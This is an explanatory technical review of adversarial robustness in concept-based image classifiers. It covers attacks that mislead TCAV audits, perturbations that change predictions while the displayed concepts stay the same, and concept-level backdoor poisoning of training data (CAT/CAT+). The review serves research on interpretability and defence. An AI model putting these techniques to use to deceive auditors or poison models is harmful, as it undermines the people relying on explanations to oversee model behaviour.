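TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) explains an ordinary network after training. To test whether stripes matter to the category "zebra", a user collects pictures of stripes and pictures of other things. TCAV fits a linear boundary between the network's representations of the two sets at one layer. The vector perpendicular to this boundary points toward "more striped". TCAV then calculates how much the zebra score rises when the representation of a zebra photograph moves in that direction, and averages the result over many zebra photographs.

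The whole test depends on a few dozen example pictures, which Brown and Kvinge attack in their 2023 workshop paper, *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*. Their token-pushing attack perturbs each example picture, or token, by at most 8/255 per pixel value. In the untargeted version, PGD moves the tokens' representations towards the average of unrelated pictures, so that the fitted vector no longer points towards stripes. In the targeted version, it moves them towards the average of another concept. The attack leaves the zebra photographs and the classifier unchanged, so the category predictions cannot change.

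The untargeted attack greatly reduced the measured importance of "scaly" for snakes, but the effect varied with the layer and species. The targeted attack moved pictures of corgis towards a honeycomb texture, and TCAV then rated corgis as important to the category "honeycomb". Perturbations computed on one network also lowered the score for stripes and zebras on two networks with different architectures, except in one block of one of them.

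Brown and Kvinge also attacked a concept-guided method that draws pictures of what a neuron responds to. On a measure of visual difference, two normal runs differed by 0.26, while the attacked run differed from them by 1.39 and 1.34. Random noise on the tokens produced differences of 1.21 and 1.14, so most of the damage seems to come from the method's sensitivity to any noise rather than from the attacker's choice of direction.

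An auditor using TCAV could reach a false conclusion about a model that nobody has altered, whereas a concept attack on a CBM affects one image at a time.

### Concepts extracted from ordinary networks

*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* treats recurring components of a network's activations as concepts. It covered five ordinary image networks and 42,000 perturbed images. All the attacks were designed to change the predicted category to a specific target, so they cannot show whether the concepts would change if the category stayed fixed.

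When an attack caused fire trucks to be classified as taxis, the component for the bottom of the cabin was no longer the most important, and the component for the windscreen highlighted different parts of the picture. One strong attack introduced a component that the researchers could not interpret. Other components had no close counterpart after an attack, which the researchers count as a changed concept.

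The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the category, changed the fewest concepts in every network. Sometimes it replaced none, but it still affected their importance. In one case, the correlation between the components' ranks before and after the attack was only 0.6. The size of the perturbation may not be the only reason it changed fewer concepts. The stronger attacks pushed the network's confidence in the target category close to 100%, while Carlini-Wagner stopped short of that, so it also had to change the category prediction less.

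The paper also split the perturbations' effects on the activations into components. Moving an image's activations along one or two of these components was often enough to produce the target category. The components were similar for different starting categories, so an attack that changed the prediction from fire truck to taxi had much in common with one that changed it from orange to taxi. In these networks, changing the category and changing the extracted concepts are therefore largely the same thing.

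### CBMs built from vision-language models

Newer CBMs do not need human annotation. A language model can propose the concepts, and a vision-language model such as CLIP can score how well each concept matches an image. Baniecki and Biecek name this automatic generation and labelling as a possible way to manipulate a CBM, since an attacker could interfere with the concepts before the model learns them.

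Attackers can also alter the input image. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), attacks reduced the accuracy of unprotected CLIP from 59.69% to 1.15% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and from 87.44% to 1.04% on pictures of pets. With the paper's defence, accuracy under attack was 58.42% on ImageNet and 81.68% on the pet pictures.

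In these tests, CLIP scored category names, not concepts. But it scores "a bird with a striped chest" in the same way as "a sparrow", by comparing the text with the picture, so a CBM that takes its concept scores directly from CLIP should be open to the same perturbations. The damage could differ considerably in size, because an attacker can change a category by raising one wrong name's score above the right one's, but has to shift many concept scores at once to spoil a description. In other designs, CLIP only labels the training pictures, and a separate network learns to predict the concepts. An attacker would then have to target that network, and CLIP's own accuracy under attack is little evidence of how well that network would resist.

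## When does a wrong concept change the category?

In a CBM, a wrong concept can affect the category only through the category predictor f. Whether the category changes depends on how far the concept's score moved, how much weight f gives it, and how far the predicted category was ahead of the others. If f is linear, this can be calculated exactly.

### The score gap

For the bird photographs, Koh and colleagues use a single linear layer as f. For each species, it multiplies each concept's value by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. It outputs the species with the highest score.

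Let G be the gap between the scores of the predicted species and the runner-up. For each concept j, let dⱼ be its weight for the predicted species minus its weight for the runner-up, so a positive dⱼ means that the concept favours the predicted species. If a perturbation changes the concept values by Δc₁, Δc₂ and so on, then

new gap = G + d₁Δc₁ + d₂Δc₂ + … + d_TΔc_T,

where T is the number of concepts. The runner-up overtakes when the weighted changes reduce the gap by more than G.

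Suppose a model classifies a photograph as a song sparrow with a gap of 4. It predicts that four concepts are present: "striped chest" (d = 3), "brown wings" (d = 1), "cone-shaped beak" (d = 1) and "long tail" (d = 0.5). A concept has the value 1 if present and 0 if absent.

| Concepts erased | Gap | Category |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Song sparrow |
| Striped chest | 1 | Song sparrow |
| Striped chest, brown wings | 0 | Tie |
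| Striped chest, brown wings, cone-shaped beak | −1 | Runner-up |
| Brown wings, cone-shaped beak, long tail | 1.5 | Song sparrow |

The last two rows both have three wrong concepts, but the category changes in only one of them. To change it by erasure alone, an attacker has to remove the striped chest and at least two other concepts. Adding false concepts can also change it. If "yellow eyebrow" favours the runner-up by 2, adding it after erasing the striped chest moves the gap from 1 to −1, so the model predicts the runner-up.

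The prediction survives only if the condition holds against every other category, because a species other than the runner-up can overtake the song sparrow. A third species might trail by 5 but depend much less on a striped chest, so that d is 6 for that comparison. Erasing the stripes would then put the third species ahead by 1, while the original runner-up would still be 1 behind the song sparrow.

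The knee model is more complicated because Koh and colleagues use a small three-layer network for f. The effect of one concept can then depend on the values of the others, and the formula holds only approximately, for small changes. (Neural probabilistic circuits also depart from the formula, since they use whole combinations of attributes.) When Koh and colleagues replaced the network with a linear layer, the grades were about as accurate, but correcting concepts by hand improved them less, for reasons they could not explain. These were corrections rather than attacks, but they show that two models with similar accuracy can respond differently to the same kind of change in their concepts.

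### Changes that cancel

Concept changes can also cancel exactly. Suppose an attacker erases "brown wings", which reduces the gap by 1, and adds "white wing bars", which was absent and favours the song sparrow by 1. The model now has two concepts wrong, but the gap is still 4.

These changes cancel for one rival category but might not cancel for another. With K categories, the predicted category has K − 1 score differences from the rest, and keeping each difference fixed imposes one linear equation on the T concept changes. At least T − (K − 1) independent directions therefore satisfy all the equations. An attacker can move the concept values any distance along such a direction without changing any of the score differences.

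| Dataset | Concepts (T) | Categories (K) | Guaranteed directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptMNIST | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| CUB | 112 | 200 | None, since 112 − 199 is negative |

These counts assume a linear category predictor. The knee model outputs a single severity number from ten concepts, so with a linear predictor, the concept values could change in at least nine independent directions without changing that number.

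On CUB, an attacker may have no direction that leaves all the score differences unchanged. The differences can still shift as long as no other species overtakes the predicted one, so a photograph with a wide score gap allows larger concept changes than one with a narrow gap. The category term in the attacks of Sinha and colleagues helps the attacker by widening the gap. After their confounding attack on the joint CUB model, the predicted concepts had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.20 to the original ones, which suggests that the gap can allow large concept changes.

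An attacker may be unable to use a direction that exists mathematically. If f accepts only yes-or-no concepts, each concept can only switch between 0 and 1, so the attacker can't lower one by 1 and raise another by 0.4. The attacker also has to produce the concept changes by altering pixels. A CUB photograph has far more pixel values than the model has concept scores. If the gradients of those scores are linearly independent, every sufficiently small combination of concept changes has a pixel perturbation that produces it, but that perturbation may exceed the budget.

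### Probabilities and yes-or-no decisions

The sparrow example used concept values of exactly 0 and 1. A CBM can instead pass on the probability that each concept is present, which changes how the displayed concepts relate to the category.

In the table below, the gap again starts at 4. The present concepts are the same four as before, with a total weight of 5.5. There are also four absent concepts, each favouring the runner-up by 1.

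| Change in the concept probabilities | New gap if f receives probabilities | New gap if f receives yes-or-no decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The four present concepts fall from 0.55 to 0.45 | 3.45, so the category stays | −1.5, so the category changes |
| The four present concepts fall from 1 to 0.55, and the four absent ones rise from 0 to 0.45 | −0.275, so the category changes | 4, so the category stays |

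In the first row, all four concepts cross the 0.5 threshold and become wrong, but their probabilities barely change. This helps explain how an attacker can erase concepts without changing the category. Sinha and colleagues count a concept as erased if its score is below 0.5 after the attack, so a small drop can be enough. In the second row, the probabilities change a lot without crossing the threshold, and the category changes even though every concept stays correct.

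Giving f yes-or-no decisions rules out the second kind of failure but makes the first kind of change more damaging. If the probability of "striped chest" falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the gap shrinks by 0.06 when f receives probabilities and by 3 when it receives decisions. Decisions keep the category consistent with the concepts a user sees, but an attack can still change both.

Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models pass raw concept scores to the category predictor, and these scores have no upper or lower limit. Raising a score from 2 to 8 increases the concept's probability only from 0.88 to 0.9997, and the concept counts as present throughout, but the category predictor's input grows by 6. An attacker who erases one concept can therefore make up for the lost score by strengthening another that is already present, and a user who sees only "present" and "absent" would not notice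 this second change.

Replacing raw concept scores with probabilities or rounded values reduced accuracy. When Koh and colleagues passed on probabilities in the joint bird model, its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, although manual corrections worked better. They suspect that squashing the scores to between 0 and 1 makes training harder. In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, rounding the concept predictions to 0 or 1 substantially lowered a plain CBM's accuracy on CUB, while the number of wrong concepts hardly changed.

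### Information leakage

Rounding discards any information f was using from the exact values. Some of that information is legitimate uncertainty about the concept. A chest that is probably striped (0.55) is weaker evidence for a song sparrow than one that is almost certainly striped (0.95). But the values can also carry information unrelated to the named concept, which researchers call information leakage.

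Suppose two species both have striped chests, but the recogniser tends to output 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other because their heads look different. A yes-or-no answer would be the same for both, but a predictor that receives the score can use it to infer head shape and tell the species apart. An attacker who lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7 may then change the predicted species, even though "striped chest" is still correctly predicted as present.

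Sinha and Zhang describe leakage as the first major problem that researchers identified in CBMs. According to their survey, training concepts and category jointly caused significant leakage even when the concepts were explicitly decorrelated. One proposed cause is that a short list of concepts cannot hold all the information in an image that helps to identify the category, so training pushes the extra information into the concept scores. The survey also cites an experiment in which CBMs continued to predict a concept after researchers masked the part of the image that showed it, so the scores must have depended on something else in the image.

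Leakage can easily arise on ConceptShapes, a synthetic dataset introduced in the paper on hybrid models. Each image contains two shapes, and the category is the pair, such as "triangle-rectangle". The concepts describe the size, colour, outline and stripes of the shapes and, in some versions, the background, but none names a shape. In the main experiments, each category has a set of typical concepts, each present in 98% of its images, so the concepts predict the category well but not perfectly. A CBM can predict it better if its concept scores also encode the shapes, and training on the category encourages this.

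It is harder to say how much of the accuracy lost through rounding on CUB was due to leakage. Rounding removes legitimate uncertainty along with leaked information, and the recogniser in that experiment had not learned the concepts well. It got 15 or more of the 112 concepts wrong on about half of the photographs. The concepts themselves contain enough information to identify the species, since a logistic regression given the true concepts classified every bird correctly.

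### Keeping the concepts and changing the category

The attack in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* exploits the room between the exact scores and the displayed concepts to change the category without changing any yes-or-no concept prediction. It starts with an image that the CBM classifies correctly and proceeds as follows:

1. Record which concepts the model predicts as present.
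2. Stop and count a failure if any of these predictions has changed. Stop and count a success if the category has changed and the concepts have not.
3. For each pixel, find the direction of change that raises the category loss, as in ordinary PGD.
4. Find the sensitive concepts, which are those whose raw scores lie within γ of the threshold. The raw threshold is 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5.
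5. For each sensitive concept, find the pixels whose planned change would push it towards the threshold. Multiply the changes to those pixels by β, a number between −1 and 0.
6. Stop and count a failure if this applies to every pixel. Otherwise take the step, bring the image back within the permitted range, and return to step 2.

With β = 0, the attack does not change the troublesome pixels in that step. A negative β moves them slightly in the opposite direction, which pushes the sensitive concept back from the threshold. The best setting was −0.1, but other values gave very similar results.

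For example, suppose "brown wings" has a raw score of 0.05 and γ is 0.1, so the concept is present but sensitive. If darkening a pixel would help the runner-up but also lower the score for brown wings, the attack brightens that pixel a little instead. It still darkens other pixels where doing so helps the runner-up without weakening the concept.

The table gives the share of correctly classified test images for which the category changed and all the concept predictions stayed the same.

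| Dataset | Attack that protects the concepts | Ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | 57.4% | 16.2% |
| ConceptShapes, 10 categories and 5 concepts | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| ConceptShapes, 21 categories and 9 concepts | 26.6% | 22.5% |

On ConceptShapes, ordinary PGD, which does not try to preserve the concept predictions, was almost as successful as the attack that does. Preserving them helped much more on CUB, probably because CUB has more concepts, and an attempt fails if any one of the 112 changes.

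The success rate on CUB is the highest, but it is weaker evidence that a model can predict the concepts correctly and still get the category wrong. Many of this model's concept predictions on CUB were wrong before the perturbation, so the ones that stayed the same were not necessarily correct. The model learned the ConceptShapes concepts properly, so the success rates of 27% and 36% there are better evidence.

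The perturbations may also have differed greatly in size. The step settings allowed a pixel value to change by at most 0.0225 on CUB (300 steps of 0.000075) and 0.8 on ConceptShapes (800 steps of 0.001), the latter enough to take a pixel most of the way from black to white. The attack's nominal limit of 1 per pixel value was too loose to matter. Each run stopped at its first success, so the actual changes may have been much smaller, but the paper does not report them. However, a stronger algorithm could probably succeed more often. This one fails as soon as a concept flips, and the paper suggests letting it backtrack instead.

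### Connections that bypass the concepts

The experiments attacked plain CBMs, so the attack does not require the paper's hybrid models, which give the category predictor f information that does not pass through the concepts. It does require f to receive graded concept values, and it could never succeed if f received only yes-or-no concept decisions.

A bypass would remove that guarantee. Two of the hybrid designs have a skip connection that carries image features around the concept layer to the output. The third predicts the concepts at successive layers and passes them on together with the network's last hidden layer. All three are designed for accuracy when training images are scarce, not for interpretability. On CUB, rounding the concept predictions changed the hybrids' accuracy very little, but it changed the plain CBM's accuracy more. On a version of ConceptShapes whose concepts carried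 no information about the category, the hybrids performed no worse than a network without concepts. Both results suggest the hybrids can classify images largely from features that bypass the concepts.

With a linear output layer, these features add their own terms to the score gap. An attacker could reduce the gap through the features alone, without changing any concept score. The hybrids may therefore be more vulnerable than plain CBMs to this kind of attack, but the paper does not test them.

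A bypass also makes the error harder to correct. Koh and colleagues point out that a user cannot cleanly correct one concept in such a model, because the direct connection may carry information about the same concept. Suppose a perturbation removes the sparrow's stripes both from the concept list and from the features that bypass it. A user who restores "striped chest" corrects only the list, and the features still push the prediction towards a bird without stripes. In the extreme case, a network predicts the concepts and the category separately from the same internal features, and editing the concepts has no effect on the category.

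Some researchers have nevertheless proposed bypasses as a remedy for leakage. Sinha and Zhang describe designs with a side channel or a residual stream that carries the extra information separately, so that training is less likely to encode it in the concept scores. This could make the concept scores more faithful to their names, but a user who sees only the concepts would see less of what determines the category. Koh and colleagues suggest regularising the direct connection, or training it so that it cannot use information the concepts already provide.

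### Planting a link between concepts and category

The attacks described so far exploit the weights that f has learned from clean data. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can instead make chosen concept values determine the category. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, call their version of this backdoor CAT, for concept-level backdoor attacks.

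The attacker chooses a target species and a trigger, which is a set of concepts with fixed values. In some training examples from other species, the attacker overwrites those concept annotations with the trigger and changes the label to the target species, but leaves the photographs unchanged. A CBM trained on this data learns to output the target species when the trigger appears in its concept layer. CAT chooses concepts that were originally only weakly associated with the target, while a stronger variant, CAT+, selects concepts and values one at a time according to how strongly they are associated with the target.

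On CUB, Lai and colleagues used 20 trigger concepts out of 116 and poisoned 10% of the training data. They first tested CAT+ by writing the trigger directly into the concept layer. This made the model output the target species for 93.01% of birds from other species, compared with 5.78% when they chose the trigger concepts at random. The poisoning lowered accuracy on clean test images from 80.70% to 75.53%. Success varied widely by target species.

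An attacker normally cannot edit the concept layer of a deployed model directly, and has to change the image to make the recogniser output the trigger. Lai and colleagues trained an image generator to perturb each photograph so that the poisoned model would predict the trigger concepts. This end-to-end attack succeeded 53.29% of the time over the full CUB test set. The generator's training penalised large changes to the image but set no fixed limit on them. The reported image quality, a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 32.4 decibels, corresponds to a typical change of about 0.024 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

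The trigger concepts may not look suspicious to a user. Three computer vision experts tried to pick out 30 poisoned concept lists mixed with 30 clean ones. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of poisoned lists they found with the share of their picks that were correct, were 0.674, 0.340 and 0.061. Calling every list poisoned would have scored 0.667.

CAT is a different threat from an input perturbation alone because it requires access to the training data. The attacks of Sinha and colleagues and the attack that protects the concepts work on an untampered model. The end-to-end version of CAT also requires a perturbed image at the time of use, and training its generator required the poisoned model's concept predictions, which is more access than poisoning the data provides. The end-to-end figure covers only the poisoned model, so it does not measure how often the same kind of generator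 could push an unpoisoned CBM towards the target species.

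## Does a concept layer make the category harder to attack than in an ordinary classifier?

A concept layer sometimes makes the category harder to attack, but researchers have not found a consistent advantage. The best evidence for one comes from *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* (Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues, 2024). In that study, CBMs, especially sequentially trained ones, classified more images correctly than ordinary networks under moderate attacks on the pixels. This result and the finding of Sinha and colleagues that an attacker can easily corrupt a CBM's concepts can both be true, because Rasheed and colleagues measured category accuracy rather than damage to the concepts.

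Zhang and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement by testing ordinary classifiers and CBMs on the same generated images. Which model was more robust depended on the perturbation, the categories and the underlying network.

### A comparison between networks with the same layers

Rasheed and colleagues gave the ordinary network the same layers as the CBMs and changed only the training. On CUB, every model reduces the photograph to 112 numbers and predicts the species from those. A CBM is trained to make these numbers predict the annotated concepts, while the ordinary network can use them for whatever helps to predict the species. The researchers then attacked the category prediction with PGD, using an infinity-norm budget.

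On ConceptMNIST, the models were about equally accurate without a perturbation. At perturbation budgets above 0.1, the sequential CBM's accuracy was 2.15 percentage points higher than the joint CBM's and 3.67 points higher than the ordinary network's.

The results on CUB depended more on the budget. The ordinary network was the most accurate on unperturbed photographs and at budgets from 0.0005 to 0.001. The sequential CBM was the most accurate at larger budgets. At 0.005, it led the joint CBM by 9.03 points and the ordinary network by 10.7. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.005 is slightly more than one of the usual 256 brightness levels.

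The CBMs' advantage disappeared after adversarial training. The ordinary network then did slightly better than the CBMs on ConceptMNIST and about 9 points better on CUB. On CUB, it also did better under attack budgets not used in training.

Rasheed and colleagues also attacked these hardened models with Carlini-Wagner and a similar method, DeepFool. On CUB, the ordinary network did best against both. On ConceptMNIST, the joint CBM usually did best against Carlini-Wagner, and the sequential CBM did best against DeepFool at budgets above 0.1. The researchers did not try these methods on the models without adversarial training, so their evidence that a concept layer helps by itself comes only from PGD attacks.

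### Filtering or flat gradients?

Rasheed and colleagues think the concept layer filters out details that are irrelevant to the category, which leaves the attacker less to exploit. They measure vulnerability by the size of the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, this gradient is the product of how strongly the pixels affect the concepts and how strongly the concepts affect the category. They argue that filtering makes the gradient smaller in a CBM than in an ordinary network.

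The chain rule does not establish whether a concept layer makes the category harder to attack, because the ordinary network has the same two stages and its gradient is also a product. Suppose a small pixel change moves a CBM's concept score by 0.04, and the category score moves twice as far, by 0.08. In the ordinary network, the same change might move the middle neuron by 0.03 or by 0.06, which would move the category score by 0.06 or 0.12. We have to measure the gradients to know which network's is larger. The number of neurons can't explain the difference either, since both networks reduce a bird photograph to 112 numbers.

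The paper also makes an argument from information theory, but it does not show that the concept layer helps against an attack. The argument compares the uncertainty about the category given the image and its concepts with the uncertainty given the image alone. The difference is always zero, because a CBM computes its concepts from the image and they add no information to it.

A small gradient can also make a model look more robust than it is. PGD follows the gradient, so if the loss is almost flat around an image, PGD may miss a harmful perturbation within the budget. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation.

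*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in models whose training explicitly penalises keeping information about the image. Earlier work had reported that such models could withstand PGD better than adversarially trained networks. On handwritten digits, restarting PGD from more random points reduced the accuracy of one type of these models to zero.

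On CIFAR10, some ordinary, undefended networks looked more robust under a single PGD run than the network Mądry and colleagues had hardened, which kept 46% accuracy. A stronger combination of attacks reduced the ordinary networks' accuracy to zero, while the best information bottleneck model kept 15.8%. The information bottleneck models may therefore have had some real advantage, but a much smaller one than the PGD results suggested.

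CBMs are not trained with this penalty, so the result does not refute Rasheed and colleagues, but it does mean that a lead under PGD needs checking with other attacks. They mention neither random restarts nor a test for gradient obfuscation. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, also reduced nearly all the image classifiers without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. The models might retain more accuracy under AutoAttack at the very small budgets used on CUB, but the sequential CBM's lead could still shrink.

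### Perturbing generated images

Zhang and colleagues perturb pictures that an image generator produces from a latent code, rather than the pixels of existing photographs. Inside the generator, they place a module from *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The module converts the generator's internal features into concept values and then back into features, which the generator uses to produce the image.

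This allows two kinds of perturbation:

- A **geometric perturbation** adds random noise to the latent code, with a 2-norm of at most ε. The picture changes continuously, without the researchers choosing which concepts change.
- A **semantic perturbation** picks τ concepts at random and reverses them. Each concept has one value for "present" and one for "absent", and the perturbation swaps the two. If "yellow wing" has the values 2.1 and −0.7, they become −0.7 and 2.1, and the generator should draw the bird without a yellow wing.

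The generator often fails to draw the requested change. When Kulkarni and colleagues tested the module on generated faces, about 47% of the interventions succeeded, so a budget of five swaps doesn't guarantee five visible changes.

The ordinary classifier is a ResNet-50, a common image network. For the CBM, Zhang and colleagues use the same network with its weights unchanged. They find a direction in its internal features for each concept, much as TCAV does, and predict the category from the image's position along these directions. This is a post-hoc CBM, which adds the concept layer after the main network has finished training.

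They use CUB and RIVAL-10, a dataset of about 26,000 images in ten everyday categories with 18 annotated concepts. On CUB, they keep only 15 concepts. They test only generated images on which the two classifiers agree, and treat the shared prediction as the correct category.

### Random perturbations and changes of category

Zhang and colleagues measure the prediction flip rate, the concept flip rate (counted here on the generator's concepts), and decision function sensitivity. Decision function sensitivity is the average 2-norm distance between the CBM's concept scores before and after the perturbation.

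The table gives their results on CUB. The p-values compare the two classifiers' prediction flip rates, with a Holm–Bonferroni correction for making nine comparisons.

| Perturbation | Concepts flipped | Decision function sensitivity | Category changes, ordinary | Category changes, CBM | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0.098 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 42.2% | 46.6% | 0.086 |
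| ε = 0.3 | 2.14 | 3.26 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0.098 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3.15 | 4.08 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 0.098 |
| ε = 0.8 | 4.10 | 4.84 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 0.098 |
| τ = 1 | 1 | 1.87 | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0.098 |
| τ = 2 | 2 | 2.57 | 58.4% | 60.9% | 0.073 |
| τ = 5 | 5 | 3.61 | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.032 |
| τ = 10 | 10 | 4.46 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 0.098 |

The CBM changed its category more often in all nine rows. All nine differences had p-values below 0.05 before correction, but only the one at τ = 5 remained significant after it. The tests probably have more serious problems than the correction. Each compares five random subsets of 200 images from the same pool, and the subsets can overlap, so they are not five independent experiments. The tests also cannot show whether the two classifiers would differ in the same way if retrained.

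On RIVAL-10, the geometric perturbations almost never changed either model's prediction. Even ten semantic swaps changed the ordinary classifier's prediction for 6.2% of images and the CBM's for 6.1%. The categories are so easy to tell apart that this test could hardly reveal a difference between the models.

A changed category is also not necessarily a mistake in these tests. If the generator reverses ten of a bird's 15 concepts, the new picture may show a different species, and a good classifier should then change its answer. Large changes in the latent code can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues have no independent label for the perturbed image, so their flip rates include both errors and correct responses to a different picture.

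Zhang and colleagues note that decision function sensitivity closely tracks the CBM's category changes. On CUB, ranking the settings by sensitivity gives the same order as ranking them by the CBM's flip rate, except that ε = 0.1 and τ = 1 are swapped. For the ordinary classifier, which has no concept layer, the two rankings match exactly, so sensitivity may mainly reflect how much the picture changed. The results therefore do not show that unstable concept scores caused the CBM's category changes.

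### Certificates for latent noise and concept swaps

Random tests can miss the worst perturbation within a budget, so Zhang and colleagues use randomised smoothing to obtain a guarantee. They classify many noisy versions of the same generated image and take a vote. If one category wins by a large enough margin, then provably no perturbation below a certain size can change the winner.

For latent noise, they draw random values from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning category has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, the certified radius is

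R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.1 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.13. No change to the latent code with a 2-norm below 0.13 can then change the vote.

For concept swaps, the noise reverses each of the generator's concepts with probability ρ. Suppose ρ is 0.2, the winning category has 95% of the votes, and an attacker reverses "yellow wing". The attack reduces the share of noisy versions with the original wing colour from 80% to 20%. In the worst case, every vote against the winner came from versions with the reversed colour, so the winner had all the votes from versions with the original colour and three-quarters of the rest. After the attack, it still has at least 20% + (¾ × 80%) = 80% of the votes, so the certificate covers one swap.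 If the winner had started with 85% of the votes, the worst case would be 40%, and there would be no certificate.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the probabilities from 1,000 noisy versions and use cautious bounds, so each certificate holds with at least 95% confidence.

| CUB, latent noise | Ordinary: vote matches the reference | CBM: vote matches the reference | Ordinary: average radius | CBM: average radius |
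|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.01 | 96.2% | 97.4% | 0.0228 | 0.0215 |
| σ = 0.05 | 88.4% | 84.9% | 0.0747 | 0.0672 |
| σ = 0.10 | 81.7% | 77.2% | 0.1034 | 0.0918 |
| σ = 0.30 | 62.4% | 57.1% | 0.1263 | 0.1183 |

The ordinary classifier had a larger average radius than the CBM at every noise level. For concept swaps on CUB, the average radius never exceeded 0.009 for the ordinary classifier or 0.002 for the CBM. Since the radius is a whole number of swaps, fewer than 1% of the images included in the average had a guarantee against even one swap.

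On RIVAL-10, the two classifiers had almost identical latent radii, always about 2.46 times σ. The nearly constant ratio suggests that the votes were close to unanimous and that the number of samples limited the radius. With ρ = 0.2, the certificates covered an average of 3.00 concept swaps for the ordinary classifier and 3.08 for the CBM.

These certificates do not guarantee robustness to pixel perturbations. The latent certificate covers only pictures that the generator produces from nearby latent codes. An attacker who edits pixels directly can make a picture that no nearby code would produce, even if the edit is too small to see. The concept certificate covers swaps inside the generator, not errors in the CBM's concept predictions. They also apply only to the vote over many noisy pictures, not to an ordinary prediction from one picture.

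### Chosen perturbations in the generator

Zhang and colleagues also used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, to attack the generator and classifier together. The attacker could change either the latent code or the generator's concept values. The budgets for concept values were only 0.01 and 0.03, so this attack presumably shifted those values slightly instead of swapping whole concepts.

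| What the attacker changes | Budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CBM | Accuracy with smoothing, ordinary | Accuracy with smoothing, CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 47% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% | 16.5% | 33.5% |
| Concept values | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% | 80.5% | 71% |
| Concept values | 0.03 | 44% | 41% | 58.5% | 55.5% |

The CBM was more accurate than the ordinary classifier when the attacker changed the latent code and less accurate when the attacker changed the concept values. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the concept layer reduces sensitivity to geometric changes but gives the attacker another way to attack the model. The second claim needs qualification because the attacker never changes the CBM's concept layer directly, and both classifiers receive a picture from the altered generator. The CBM may be more sensitive to these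 pictures because its concepts resemble the generator's, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The paper describes the attack as a stress test, not a head-to-head comparison. It reports no significance tests for the attack results, and some of the gaps are small. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 images. If so, the gap between 44% and 41% is only six images.

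The CBM was more robust than the ordinary classifier to latent attacks, but it changed category slightly more often in the random tests and had smaller certified radii. These results are compatible, because one classifier can be less robust than another to typical noise but more robust to perturbations in the worst direction. However, APGD also follows gradients, and Zhang and colleagues used it with only one loss function, so gradient obfuscation could explain part of the CBM's lead, as it could in Rasheed and colleagues' results.

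### Similar categories and larger vocabularies

Because RIVAL-10 was so easy, Zhang and colleagues made harder versions by adding categories that were either similar or dissimilar to the original ten. They also repeated the test with DenseNet-161, another image network. The table gives the share of images whose category changed under a geometric perturbation of ε = 0.3.

| Categories | ResNet-50 | CBM on ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 | CBM on DenseNet-161 |
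|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Ten similar ones added | 8.01% | 6.10% | 6.68% | 9.95% |
| Ten dissimilar ones added | 0.47% | 0.61% | 0.12% | 0.29% |

Every model was less stable when the categories were similar. This fits the score gap described in the previous section, since a similar-looking category is likely to score almost as high as the predicted one.

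Zhang and colleagues also conclude that concept layers are particularly useful when categories are similar, but this doesn't hold across their own experiments. The ResNet-50 results support it, and the CBM's lead was larger when only five similar categories were added: it changed its prediction for 6.94% of images, against 10.06% for ResNet-50. But with ten similar categories and ten concept swaps, DenseNet-161 changed its prediction for 14.14% of images and its CBM for 22.17%. The CBM was also slightly less stable under random perturbations on CUB, which has many similar categories.

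The number of concepts has no simple effect either. With ten swaps on the original RIVAL-10 categories, the category changed as follows:

| Number of concepts | Ordinary classifier | CBM |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.79% | 5.74% |
| 27 | 9.42% | 9.29% |
| 36 | 2.65% | 3.11% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that some extra concepts are redundant and harmless to swap, while others are correlated and make the CBM less stable. But the flip rate of the ordinary classifier, which doesn't use the concepts, rises and falls in the same way, so most of the variation must come from the pictures. A different vocabulary changes what the generator does when it swaps ten concepts, and ten is also a smaller share of a 36-concept vocabulary than of an 18-concept one.

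Rasheed and colleagues avoided this problem when they added concepts such as closed loops and intersecting lines to ConceptMNIST, because they attacked the digit images directly. The ordinary network was always the least accurate under attack. The joint CBM did about as badly with up to three added concepts, became more accurate than the sequential CBM at four, and then fluctuated. This suggests that the choice of concepts matters more than their number, but the experiment did not separate the two effects.

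### A prototype network under the same perturbations

The generator can test any image classifier, whether or not it predicts concepts. Zhang and colleagues used it to compare ResNet with PixPNet, a prototype network, on generated birds. With latent noise of σ = 0.05, the category changed for 24.0% of images with ResNet and 28.7% with PixPNet. When each concept had a 10% chance of reversal, it changed for 34.0% and 36.6%. The category also changed more often with PixPNet at the higher level of each kind of noise.

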